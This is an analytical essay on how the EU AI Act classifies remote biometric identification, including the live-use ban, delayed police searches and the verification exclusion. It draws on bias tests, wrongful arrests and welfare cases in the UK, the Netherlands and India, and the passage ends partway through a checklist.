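
| | Ban on real-time police use | High-risk entry |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Law enforcement authorities and those acting on their behalf | Public and private |
| Places | Publicly accessible physical places | Any place, including private property and online |
| Timing | Real-time only | Real-time and delayed |
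| What the rules cover | Use | Placing on the market and use |

A remote biometric identification system can be high-risk even if the camera is not in a publicly accessible space. In an example from the European Commission, a camera on private property records a suspected burglar, and software then identifies the person from the image.

Article 3 defines a publicly accessible space broadly, as any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry is subject to conditions. A shopping centre qualifies, and so does a stadium that requires a ticket. Whether a space is publicly accessible can decide whether police break the ban, but it does not affect whether the system meets the definition in point 1(a). Because the space must be physical, the ban does not cover the internet, but the Commission accepts that identification in virtual spaces can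 be remote and therefore high-risk.

The two rules also apply at different stages. The European Commission explained in 2025 that the ban covers only the use of real-time systems, so a company may still sell one that meets the high-risk requirements.

Under Article 3, someone who uses an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. A householder who runs face recognition on a garden camera for personal purposes would therefore not have a deployer's duties, but the company that sold the system would still have a provider's duties if the product met the three conditions.

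## Why delayed identification is high-risk and not banned

Police in the EU generally may not use live face recognition in a public square, but the Act lets them run the same software on a recording the next day. Lawmakers justified the difference mainly by the speed of live use, which can lead to an arrest before anyone has had time to check a match. Critics answer that a recording reveals as much about the people in it as live video does. Police experience suggests that extra time often fails to prevent errors, although live use does carry its own danger.

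### When a delay becomes significant

Article 3 of the Act defines real-time identification as happening "without a significant delay", and includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". All other remote identification counts as delayed, but the Act does not specify how long a significant delay is.

Under Recital 17, real-time systems use live or "near-live" material, while delayed systems use pictures or footage that existed before anyone used the system on the people shown. The recital also rules out using minor delays to get round the ban, so a police force could not avoid it by holding each frame for thirty seconds before searching it.

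According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices call for a case-by-case assessment, but a delay is generally significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. This fits the concern about speed, because officers cannot stop someone who has gone. The same delay can therefore be significant in one place but not in another. Ten minutes after a concert starts, the audience is still in the hall, but ten minutes after a commuter passes a metro barrier, they may be several stations away.

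Applied on its own, the rule of thumb would favour cameras in busy places, since people leave those quickly. The wording on circumvention should stop police from deliberately delaying searches to exploit this. A system that searches each hour's recordings at the end of the hour is a harder case if it wasn't designed to evade the ban. Most passers-by have left by then, which suggests that the identification is delayed. Yet by the evening the police would know when each person on a watchlist had passed each camera.

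### What the ban covers

*Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists five conditions that must all be met for the ban in Article 5(1)(h) to apply: a remote biometric identification system, its actual use, real time, a publicly accessible space and a law enforcement purpose.

There are three exceptions to the ban on live identification. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat or a terrorist attack; and to locate or identify people suspected of the offences listed in the Act's Annex II. Each use must be "strictly necessary", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a member state must also first pass a law that meets the Act's conditions, and without one its police may not use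 live identification even to find a missing child.

The conditions and exceptions lead to these results:

| Use | Class under the Act |
|---|---|
| Police use mobile cameras in a shopping mall to spot wanted people live, and no exception applies | Banned |
| Police search live for an abducted child in a country with no law allowing it | Banned |
| Police make the same search under a national law that meets the Act's conditions | High-risk |
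| The mall's guards run a live search for known shoplifters on the mall's own account | High-risk |
| The guards run a live search on behalf of the police, and no exception applies | Banned |
| Police run a live search in a factory that is closed to the public | High-risk |
| Police search the mall's recordings the day after a robbery | High-risk |

The Act also forbids some delayed searches, in a rule outside Article 5. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, police may never use delayed identification in an untargeted way, with no link to a particular offence, criminal proceeding, threat or missing person. The Commission's examples include running face recognition on everyone in a weekend's recordings from a city centre to detect possible offenders, and scanning footage of a square after a demonstration without a suspect in mind. The hourly system described above would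 probably break this rule if the police used it as a routine check for anyone of interest.

This second prohibition binds only law enforcement, so a private company that searches its recordings for everyone on a list is subject to data protection law instead. The prohibition also does not apply yet, unlike the ban on real-time use, because it is one of the duties for deployers of high-risk systems.

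### How lawmakers drew the line

The Commission's February 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence suggested treating remote biometric identification as high-risk in every case, but did not propose a ban. A draft leaked the month before had raised the possibility of pausing face recognition in public places for three to five years. A footnote in the published version distinguished remote biometric identification from authentication.

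The Commission's proposal of April 2021 made timing decisive. It banned real-time remote identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions, and listed both real-time and delayed remote identification as high-risk. Its Annex III did not yet contain the verification exclusion. The proposal defined remote identification as identifying people at a distance, without the system's user knowing in advance whether the person would be present.

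Two months later, EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) criticized the distinction. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies found it unclear what counted as a "significant delay" and why a delay would make identification less harmful, since a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. They also objected to the focus on police, because private security use threatens privacy in the same way. They doubted that the exceptions would limit use much, because there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the cameras continuously.

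The two bodies called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces, whatever the purpose or timing. They wanted it to cover gait, voice and typing as well as faces.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022. It kept the Commission's division between live and delayed use and added the words "without their active involvement" to the definition of remote identification. It explained in the preamble that systems which only confirm a claimed identity fall outside the definition because they probably have a minor impact on fundamental rights, a reason that is now in Recital 17.

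Parliament went much further in June 2023, supporting a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Its amendments would also have banned delayed identification from recordings of public spaces, except for targeted searches linked to a specific serious crime that had already happened. A judge would have had to approve each search beforehand.

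The explicit exclusion of verification in Annex III also came from Parliament's amendments. Parliament had removed "remote" from the entry, so that it covered biometric identification in general, and added a sentence excluding verification. The final Act restored "remote" but kept that sentence, which helps explain why the two limits overlap. A phone's face lock, for example, falls outside point 1(a) both because its owner takes part and because it only verifies.

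Police use of biometric surveillance was one of the largest obstacles in the three days of talks that led to the December 2023 deal, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Some lawmakers still wanted a complete ban. The final text kept exceptions for live police use and dropped Parliament's ban on delayed use. Where Parliament had demanded a judge's approval, the final text requires authorisation for some police searches and extends that requirement to any criminal offence.

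*Prohibited AI Practices*, an academic text from 2025, notes that the AI Act contains more bans than the Commission first proposed, and credits civil society groups with an important role in safeguarding rights. However, those groups did not get the outcome they wanted on delayed identification. The Act's distinction between live and recorded material was partly a political compromise, since Parliament had voted to restrict both severely.

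### The official reasons

The European Commission gives two reasons for classifying remote identification as high-risk. Technical inaccuracies can produce biased results and lead to discrimination, for instance by age, ethnicity, gender or disability. Remote identification can also make people feel watched and deter them from speaking freely, protesting or joining associations.

These reasons apply to both live and recorded material. The European Commission's *Recital 32*, which reproduces the Act's explanation for the ban, cites the same concerns about error, bias, surveillance and protest. It adds that live use can affect the private life of a large part of the population, has an immediate impact, and leaves little opportunity for further checks or corrections. A large search of recordings can also affect many people, so the case for treating delayed use more leniently depends mainly on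 the immediacy of live use and the lack of time to check.

After a stabbing, investigators might have a clear picture of the attacker and use facial recognition software to compare it with a police database. They know that an offence took place, where it happened and roughly when, so they can limit the footage they search. They don't have to decide within seconds whether to stop someone, so they have time to compare the faces, look for other evidence and consider whether the suspect could have been there. Without the software, the police might publish the picture, which would expose the person's face to far more people.

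A total ban would also prevent delayed searches that can help people who cannot ask for help themselves. For example, police may look for a missing person in a station's recordings, or check whether a known victim of child abuse appears in newly found material.

The conditions in the Act's preamble reflect this argument. According to the European Commission's *Recital 95*, delayed identification should be strictly necessary, targeted at specific people, places and periods, and based on "a closed data set of legally acquired video footage". It should not lead to indiscriminate surveillance by police or provide a way around the ban on live use.

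### The objection that delay does not reduce intrusion

In *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight*, Jakubowska of EDRi and Maryam and Mahmoudi of Amnesty International (2023) argue that delay does not make the practice acceptable. They say that it does not restore people's anonymity, and that knowing a search is possible weeks or months later can deter someone from attending a protest, visiting an abortion clinic or meeting a journalist. The digital rights group CDT Europe (2024) similarly points out that delayed identification remains risky although it falls outside the ban. In 2021, the EDPB and EDPS had made the same point about political protests.

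Delay can even extend the reach of surveillance. A live watchlist camera can identify only people who are already on the list when they walk past, whereas authorities can search a recording for someone who attracts their interest months later, including under a new government or a new law. People who attend a demonstration therefore cannot judge their risk by whether the police are looking for them that day.

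Recordings from many cameras also show where a person has been. The Commission's draft describes police running repeated searches across several databases to map a known suspect's movements. It says such searches need prior authorisation, but the example shows that the technique critics fear is a normal investigative use.

Defenders of delayed use can reply that police can search only footage that someone kept, and that the Act requires a link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. These limits matter a good deal. A targeted search for one robbery suspect is much less intrusive than a permanent live watchlist on every street, but the two differ in scope as well as timing. Searching a month's recordings for everyone who attended a union meeting would be more intrusive than using a live camera to look for one kidnapper at one station. Scope therefore seems a better guide to intrusion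 than delay, and the Act reflects this for police by forbidding untargeted delayed searches.

### A British test of delayed searches

The best recent evidence on error comes from the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply but police have long used delayed face searches. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the results of an independent test in December 2025.

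The National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, tested the database's software, made by the German company Cognitec, for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It recruited 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and photographed them with cameras and phones. It added about 180,000 real custody photos of some 116,000 other people, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people.

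The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the reference database and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. It put the right person second in two others and could not process the picture in the remaining one.

A search without a threshold always returns candidates, so the laboratory also measured results at five thresholds. The false positive columns below show the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one candidate.

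| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Black women | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches with pictures of Black women returned a wrong person roughly 100 times as often as searches with pictures of white women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so these errors did not affect all Black people equally. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed about 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people who were in the database.

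As the laboratory points out, a false match in a delayed search usually harms someone whose photo is already in the police database, who may become a suspect. That person may have been nowhere near the scene. With a live camera, a false alert mainly harms the passer-by whom officers stop.

The laboratory also estimated who those people would be if the people in the submitted pictures matched the ethnic and gender mix of recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black and Asian people would make up 56% of the top false candidates, compared with 17.5% of arrests among the groups tested, according to the arrest figures the laboratory used. The laboratory stresses that the mix of people whose pictures police submit can affect the outcome more than bias in the software.

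These rates do not apply directly to police work. Most of the test pictures were much better than street footage, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart. The laboratory also left out human review, in which more than one officer typically examines the candidates. But the real database has about 100 times as many photos. If the false positive rate grew as it does for independent comparisons, 0.2% in the test would become about 19% with the larger database. This estimate is rough, partly because the real database has a different mix of people, but a threshold that looks safe in the test could still be unsafe in use.

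### How police handled the results

Extra time helps only if the police want fewer, better candidates. According to Liberty Investigates, forces successfully lobbied to return to a setting they knew was biased, because the more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. Documents showed the bias had been known for more than a year before the government acknowledged it.

Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a summary of the reporting, states that the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost candidates must have been the right people and others innocent, but the figures do not show how many of each. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about seven percentage points. The much larger fall in police use suggests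 that many of the lost candidates were the wrong people, that ordinary police pictures score far lower than the test pictures, or both.

Outside oversight did not catch the problem either. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said there was no evidence that the bias had caused harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design".

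The Home Office has had another algorithm, from the company Idemia, tested for a new national face-matching service, according to its *Summary* (2025). Better software could reduce the errors, though the police would still choose the threshold.

### Wrongful arrests after delayed searches

Several people have spent time in custody because of a false match in a recording. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. They had run a still from the shop's video through face recognition, which returned an old driving licence photo of Williams. The theft happened in October 2018, so investigators had well over a year to check the match.

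Randal Reid was jailed over thefts in Louisiana, though Jakubowska and colleagues report that he had never visited the state. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams about two months after the incident they were investigating. Williams was much taller and heavier than the man the victim had described, and phone data placed him elsewhere. In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, after a delayed face search wrongly pointed to him.

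In the New York case, the victim picked Williams out of a set of photos after the software had suggested him. This identification is weak evidence because the software selects people who resemble the person in the recording, so a witness who sees the selected face may make the same mistake. The Act forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a delayed search. An identification by a witness might formally satisfy that rule without making a wrongful arrest any less likely.

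These cases show that having time to review a match does not guarantee that anyone reviews it. They cannot show how often delayed searches lead to wrongful arrests, because the number of searches and the number of undiscovered errors are unknown. The cases also weaken the claim that live use is always worse for the person wrongly matched. Officers who stop the wrong person at a station can look at the person's face and check their identity on the spot, and may let them go within minutes. After a delayed search, the suspect is somewhere else, and their first contact with police may be an arrest.

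A French case shows how much can depend on the list of possible matches a search returns. According to Jakubowska and colleagues, police investigating a burglary at a logistics company in 2019 searched a government database of 8 million facial images and received a list of 200 people. They charged one of them, known as Mr H, although no physical evidence connected him with the crime. The court refused to make the police explain how the system had compiled the list, and sentenced Mr H to 18 months in prison. This account comes from campaigners and does not establish that Mr H was innocent. But at most one of the 200 people could have been the man in any one picture, so the defence needed to know why Mr H was chosen.

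### Protest and anonymity

In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights dealt with both live and delayed recognition. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. The police found pictures and a video of the protest on Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

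Glukhin argued that the police had used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and then live recognition to find him. The Russian government did not clearly deny this, and the Court accepted his account. It found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and warned that using the technology against peaceful protesters could deter others.

The judgment partly supports each side of the dispute over the AI Act. The Court treated identification from recorded images as a serious interference in itself, as the critics do. But it also required the highest level of justification for live recognition, which supports a stricter rule for real-time use. If police in an EU country did the same today, the live search would break the ban, because an unannounced peaceful protest is not among the serious crimes that qualify for an exception. The search of the Telegram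 pictures would be a high-risk use, and its legality would depend largely on fundamental rights and data protection law.

Inside the EU, police in Hamburg used delayed identification after riots at the G20 summit in July 2017. They collected recordings from their own cameras, public transport and members of the public, and used software to make templates of the faces so that investigators could search for suspects. The city's data protection commissioner ordered the police to delete the templates in December 2018, objecting that they covered many people who were not suspected of anything and that no law specifically allowed this. An administrative court set the order aside in October 2019, and the police deleted the templates in 2020.

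The Hamburg police were investigating real crimes committed in one city over a few days, which is close to what defenders of delayed use have in mind. To find the rioters, the software still had to process the faces of bystanders and peaceful demonstrators. The EDPB and EDPS raised this objection generally in 2021, arguing that remote identification may process the data of a disproportionate number of people to identify only a few. Requiring a targeted search limits whom the police look for, but the software still compares the faces of everyone else in the footage.

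Jakubowska and colleagues also cite the case of a Black Lives Matter organiser in New York. Police identified the organiser through a delayed search after a protest, then spent four hours at the organiser's apartment without a warrant. Better accuracy would not prevent the harm in cases like this, because the software may have identified the right person and the harm comes from losing anonymity at a political event.

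### How much delayed searches help

The British test shows that delayed searches can work very well with good photos of people who are in the database. No officer could compare a face with 180,000 photos by hand in a reasonable time.

The number of crimes the searches solve is much harder to estimate. The fall from 56% to 14% in Britain measures potential matches, which include innocent people. A useful measure would count the suspects whom other evidence later confirmed and estimate how many of them the police would have found anyway through witnesses, phone records or a public appeal. It would also compare those successes with the false leads and the hours officers spent on them.

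The Act may eventually produce some of this information. The European Commission says police will have to document each delayed search in the case file and send annual reports on these searches to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. But the reports may combine several deployments and leave out sensitive operational data, so they may not show how many searches led to the right person.

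The Act allows national governments to adopt stricter laws on delayed identification without waiting for that evidence. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* urges campaigners to seek national limits or a full ban, including for private users. Police could therefore be allowed to run a face search on a recording in one member state but not in another.

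## Why identity verification is left out, and whether the reason holds

Point 1(a) covers a police search of old footage but leaves out biometric verification. The stated reason is that confirming a claimed identity probably has only a minor impact on people's rights. This is convincing for a phone's face lock, but much less so for a check that people have to pass before they can work or collect food.

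### One condition or two

The verification exclusion in Annex III covers AI systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is the person they claim to be, according to the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*. The exclusion applies regardless of why someone wants the confirmation.

Recital 15 of the preamble, which Mishcon de Reya also publishes, adds a second phrase to the exclusion, "and to confirm the identity of a natural person for the sole purpose" of using a service, unlocking a device or entering secure premises. Recital 17, on the European Commission's site, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 54* use nearly the same words.

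The "and" is ambiguous. It could join two requirements, so that an exempt system must confirm a claimed identity and do so only to give someone access to something. It could join two alternatives, which would exempt access systems even if nobody claims an identity. Or the second phrase may just describe the most common uses of verification.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission places two identity checks outside point 1(a) even though neither gives the person access to a service, a device or a building. In one example, a police officer at the roadside compares a person's fingerprint with the print stored on their ID card. In another, a witness offers to prove their identity to the police in the same way. Excluding these systems also seems legally correct, because Annex III contains no access condition and a recital cannot add one.

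The case for two alternatives is a little stronger because the Commission discusses a one-to-many door scanner under the verification exclusion. But a recital cannot widen an exception, and the scanner is outside point 1(a) anyway because people knowingly step up to it. The draft says verification "may include" confirming identity for access, which fits the reading that access is only an example.

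Recital 15 excludes verification from the concept of biometric identification, Recital 17 from the definition of a remote system, and Recital 54 from the high-risk class. A plain identity check would therefore probably fall outside point 1(a) even without the exclusion sentence in Annex III. That sentence, with its word "sole", matters most for products that also do something else.

### What "sole purpose" rules out

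A product can have several steps and still have one purpose. Checking that a selfie is sharp, or that it shows a live person and not a photograph, helps to confirm the claimed identity. If a factory gate recognises a worker and the payroll software then records the time, the payroll software uses the result of the verification, but the biometric comparison probably still has a single purpose. (If access were a separate requirement, the timekeeping would be harder to defend.)

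A second biometric search differs from verifying a claimed identity. The Commission's example is a passport gate that also compares the traveller with a criminal database. A bank could do something similar by comparing an applicant's selfie with their identity document and then with the faces of everyone it has previously refused for fraud. The applicant has claimed to be one particular person, and the bank uses the second search to look for signs that they are someone else.

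Even without the exclusion, the bank's system is high-risk only if it meets the three conditions for remote biometric identification. The bank could argue that applicants are actively involved because they deliberately look into the camera, but this seems weak, at least if the bank does not tell them about the fraud search. The traveller at the passport gate also deliberately looks into the camera, and the Commission still treats the hidden second search there as remote.

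An additional purpose can also bring a product under a different entry. For example, a call centre's software might confirm callers' identities by voice and also infer whether they are angry. The second function is emotion recognition, which point 1(c) covers, and the verification exclusion in point 1(a) does not exempt it.

Recital 54 mentions one more exemption, for biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity and the protection of personal data, but Annex III has no matching sentence. The Commission's draft applies the exemption to software that anonymises personal data. It would be a stretch for a vendor to describe the bank's fraud list as cybersecurity, because the bank wants to find out who the applicant is.

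### A phone, a bank and an encrypted database

The Commission treats phone unlocking, bank logins and the onboarding of traders as outside point 1(a). It also describes an arrangement in which a central database holds everyone's biometric data but only the users have the keys. The table compares this arrangement with a phone and a typical remote bank check.

| | Phone unlock | Opening a bank account remotely | Central database with user-held keys |
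|---|---|---|---|
| What the person claims | To be the phone's owner | To be the person named on an identity document | To be the holder of a particular account |
| What the system compares | The live face and the owner's template | A selfie and the photo on the document | A live sample and the template for that account |
| Where the stored data sit | On the phone | On the document, and often on the servers of the bank or its supplier | In the operator's database, encrypted |
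| What comes back | The phone unlocks or stays locked | Acceptance, rejection or referral to staff | Acceptance or rejection |

When the phone's owner tries to unlock it, they are claiming to be the person who registered a face on it. The phone needs no name or other information about them.

The bank has a harder job because it has never met the applicant. A match shows only that the selfie and the document photo are of the same person. If a fraudster puts their own photo in a forged passport, the face check will correctly find a match but the name will be false, so the bank has to check separately that the document is genuine. A false match can also harm someone who is not there, since an impostor could open an account in their name.

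In the encrypted arrangement, each user's phone supplies the key to that user's template at login. The operator may hold a million templates, but it cannot read them without each user's key, so it cannot turn an identity check into a search by comparing a new face with all of them.

Many ordinary services offer no such protection. A bank that recognises callers by voice may be able to read all its customers' voice templates. The Commission's description of verification mentions data stored on a device, on a document, or in an encrypted database with user-held keys. If that list is complete, the bank would not be carrying out verification.

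The Commission probably does not intend this. Article 3 of the Act has no condition about storage, and elsewhere the draft guidelines exempt a bank's identity checks on callers without mentioning encryption. Even if the bank lost the exclusion, its callers might still be actively involved. But the wording needs correcting before the guidelines become final, because a national authority could reasonably take it literally.

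### The argument for a minor impact

Recital 17 calls the impact of verification minor only in comparison with remote identification, which may process the biometric data of many people without their active involvement.

A verification check involves one person and one record, while a watchlist camera processes everyone who walks past. People who present themselves to a sensor know they are being checked, so nobody can use the check to follow them secretly. They can also often refuse by typing a PIN or going to a staffed desk instead. The recital mentions the number of people processed and their involvement, but not their ability to refuse. Including it would strengthen the argument, because it is a large part of why a phone's face lock seems harmless.

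Some of the strongest critics of face recognition accept the distinction between identification and verification. Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* summarises EDRi's guide, which describes unlocking a phone or using a passport gate as something a person actively does. Verification generally needs no database of people, and the sensitive data need not be sent anywhere. EDRi wanted to ban all remote identification in publicly accessible places, live or delayed, but its proposed amendments would not have covered verification. It did warn that companies use words such as "authentication" for products that actually identify people.

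However, an impact that is minor compared with that of mass surveillance could still be serious. Verification can also produce the errors and bias that Recital 54 gives as the reason for regulating remote identification. NIST found that false rejections, the main risk for an honest user, vary less between demographic groups than false matches do. This supports the Commission's case, but the errors can still cause harm.

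The argument about numbers is also weaker than it looks, because one person may have to pass the same check repeatedly. Suppose a courier takes 250 checks a year and each has a 1% chance of wrongly failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure during the year is:

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92%

If the courier can immediately try again, the chance of failing both attempts on a given day is only one in 10,000. Over a year, about 250 out of 10,000 couriers would still fail twice in a row at some point. In practice the failures would not be independent, because an old reference photo or software that handles someone's face badly will probably make the second attempt fail as well. A small group would therefore suffer many of the errors.

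### A courier locked out of work

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the app did not regularly ask for selfies at first, but its face checks, which used Microsoft's software, later became more frequent. These checks were verification in the Act's sense because they tested whether the person asking for work was the account holder.

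In 2021, Uber Eats removed Manjang from the platform after a failed check, citing "continued mismatches" in the photos, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, helped fund the case. It said the company had not told Manjang about the process that led to the suspension or offered an effective way to challenge it. Uber Eats later restored Manjang's access but never fully explained why.

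Uber denied that automated face verification was the reason for Manjang's temporary loss of access, in a statement quoted by theHRDIRECTOR, and told BBC News that its checks include "robust human review". Manjang claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, according to Personnel Today. The parties settled before the final hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased or caused the suspension.

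The case is therefore weak evidence about bias but better evidence about the harm a failed check can do. Manjang knew about the checks and took every selfie himself, but he could not tell from this why the photos failed to match. He also could not have refused the checks and kept working through the app.

### An exam system that did not find a face

The Dutch case, which often appears in the same discussions, concerns a different technical failure. Robin Pocornie, a master's student at VU Amsterdam, took exams at home in 2020–21 using Proctorio, an anti-cheating program. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), the software used face detection to check whether anyone was in front of the webcam. It showed Pocornie messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and several times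 cut off access to the questions mid-exam.

Face detection looks for any face, while verification compares a face with a stored one. The complaint was about failed detection, so it is not evidence of false non-matches. It is still relevant because a verification system that cannot find someone's face cannot verify their identity, and a published false non-match rate might not count such failures.

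In its interim opinion of December 2022, the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination. Both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie some trouble, and research showed that face detection generally works worse on darker skin. The university then had ten weeks to rebut the presumption.

It succeeded in October 2023, when the institute accepted that the problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and the student's glasses, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). But the institute faulted the university for taking seven months to deal with the complaint. Erasmus Magazine reports that the institute attributed this delay to racial discrimination, while VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) says only that the university had not handled the complaint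 carefully enough.

Anyone who cites the case as proof that exam software discriminated against a Black student is relying on the interim opinion and ignoring the final one. The case does show how hard it is for a user to find out why such software failed.

### Food rations in India

The best measurements come from Jharkhand, an Indian state that began to require biometric authentication from people collecting subsidised food. They usually gave a fingerprint, which was checked through Aadhaar, India's national identity system. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies the change using a large randomised experiment and natural experiments.

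The randomised part covered about 15 million beneficiaries. Randomly chosen sub-districts introduced authentication before others, so the researchers could compare similar areas with and without it. Authentication alone did not reduce the amount of food lost to corruption, but it cut benefits by about 10% for people who had not previously registered an identity number with the programme.

The state later used the records of authenticated transactions to decide how much food to send to the shops. Corruption then fell, but legitimate beneficiaries also received less. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 1.5 to 2 million of them lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

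This is not a count of fingerprint errors, since some people had no registered number to authenticate against and others may have lost food because of how the state used the records. A more accurate scanner would not have helped either group. But the reforms harmed very many people by making verification a condition of receiving food, and a person who depends on the ration cannot sensibly refuse the check.

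India has since introduced a similar requirement using faces. Since July 2025, pregnant women, nursing mothers and families with young children have had to pass a face check to collect food from a nutrition programme serving 47.3 million people, according to BOOM's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*. Wrongly rejecting 1% of the people in a programme of that size would affect about 473,000.

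BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job* describes a system that uses one-to-one matching. In the article, a childcare worker tells a woman to keep her face straight, blink, and perhaps cover her head with her scarf as she had in the stored photo. According to the Pulitzer Center's summary of the investigation, the system often fails to match live faces with identity photos taken years earlier, especially when pregnancy, age or illness has changed someone's appearance.

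Nearly half of those eligible had not received rations through the system by the end of 2025, according to government data cited by BOOM. The Pulitzer Center attributes all of these cases to failed authentication, but the figure alone does not establish that. Some people may not have registered or tried to collect food, and others may have received it outside the system, so the number of failed matches is unknown.

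I-CONnect's legal commentary *Automating Exclusion* points out that India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles the women concerned to free meals and that the Supreme Court treats the right to food as part of the right to life.

The AI Act does not apply to an Indian food programme or a British employment dispute, and a European authority might offer better alternatives to people who fail a check. But Recital 17 makes a general claim about verification, and the Indian evidence shows it can be badly wrong when the check is compulsory and the service is essential.

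### Whether other law deals with the harm

A defender of the exclusion can reply that false rejection is a different kind of harm. Remote identification can take away people's anonymity without their knowledge, whereas people usually notice when a failed verification denies them something. Equality, employment, welfare and data protection law already deal with wrongful refusals. It would also be excessive to impose the full high-risk requirements on every phone lock because some employers use face checks badly.

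The difference is a good reason to keep phone locks out of an entry about remote identification. The claim that other law deals with the harm is harder to accept.

Equality law would have applied a sensible test in the Uber case. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* explains that if the check had put people with darker skin at a disadvantage, Uber would have had to show that it was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as safety. But Manjang filed the claim in October 2021, and the final hearing was not due until November 2024. He said he could not have challenged the company without help from the EHRC, his union and his lawyers.

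The Dutch student had no real opportunity to examine how the software worked, so the institute accepted general research as grounds for a presumption of discrimination, which moved the burden of proof to the university. But the institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom presented the outcome as an example of how hard algorithmic discrimination is to prove.

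Product rules could have helped before the university began using the software. The institute excused the university for not testing it in advance, partly because the university had relied on information from Proctorio during the pandemic. Proctorio's supporting research was not public. Providers of high-risk systems must test and document them before selling them, so a buyer would have more evidence than the supplier's assurances.

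Other entries in Annex III close part of the gap. The European Commission's draft has separate chapters on monitoring students for prohibited behaviour, managing work relationships, and granting or denying essential public benefits. Applied to the three kinds of case, they would give mixed results:

- Software like Proctorio would probably be high-risk if sold for monitoring students during exams. The Commission's exemption for online exams covers only authentication.
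- A face check linked to the automatic removal of couriers could be high-risk as part of a system for ending work relationships, because the Commission assesses components together when they jointly influence a decision. The position is less clear if the software only reports a mismatch and staff decide what to do.
- A face check for food rations is the hardest to place. It controls whether someone receives a benefit, but it checks who is collecting the food and not whether they qualify for it.

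Some verification systems would not fall under any of these entries. If a bank's software keeps rejecting a customer's face at login, the customer may be unable to pay the rent, but the bank is not assessing their creditworthiness or deciding on a public benefit. The customer would have to rely on the bank's complaints process and on other law.

High-risk status would also leave some problems unsolved. The testing it requires might reveal that a system works badly for some groups, but it would not register people who are missing from the database or update old photos. For someone who fails a check, the most useful protection is often another way to prove who they are, such as a PIN, or a member of staff who can overrule the software. Point 1(a) excludes verification systems whether or not the deployer provides such an alternative.

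## Systems close to the line between identification and verification

A biometric system can fall outside point 1(a) by two routes. It may only confirm a claimed identity, which is verification, or it may identify people who actively take part, in which case the identification is not remote. Five questions, taken in order, show whether a system has either way out:

1. Does the system use biometric data from a living person? If not, point 1 does not apply.
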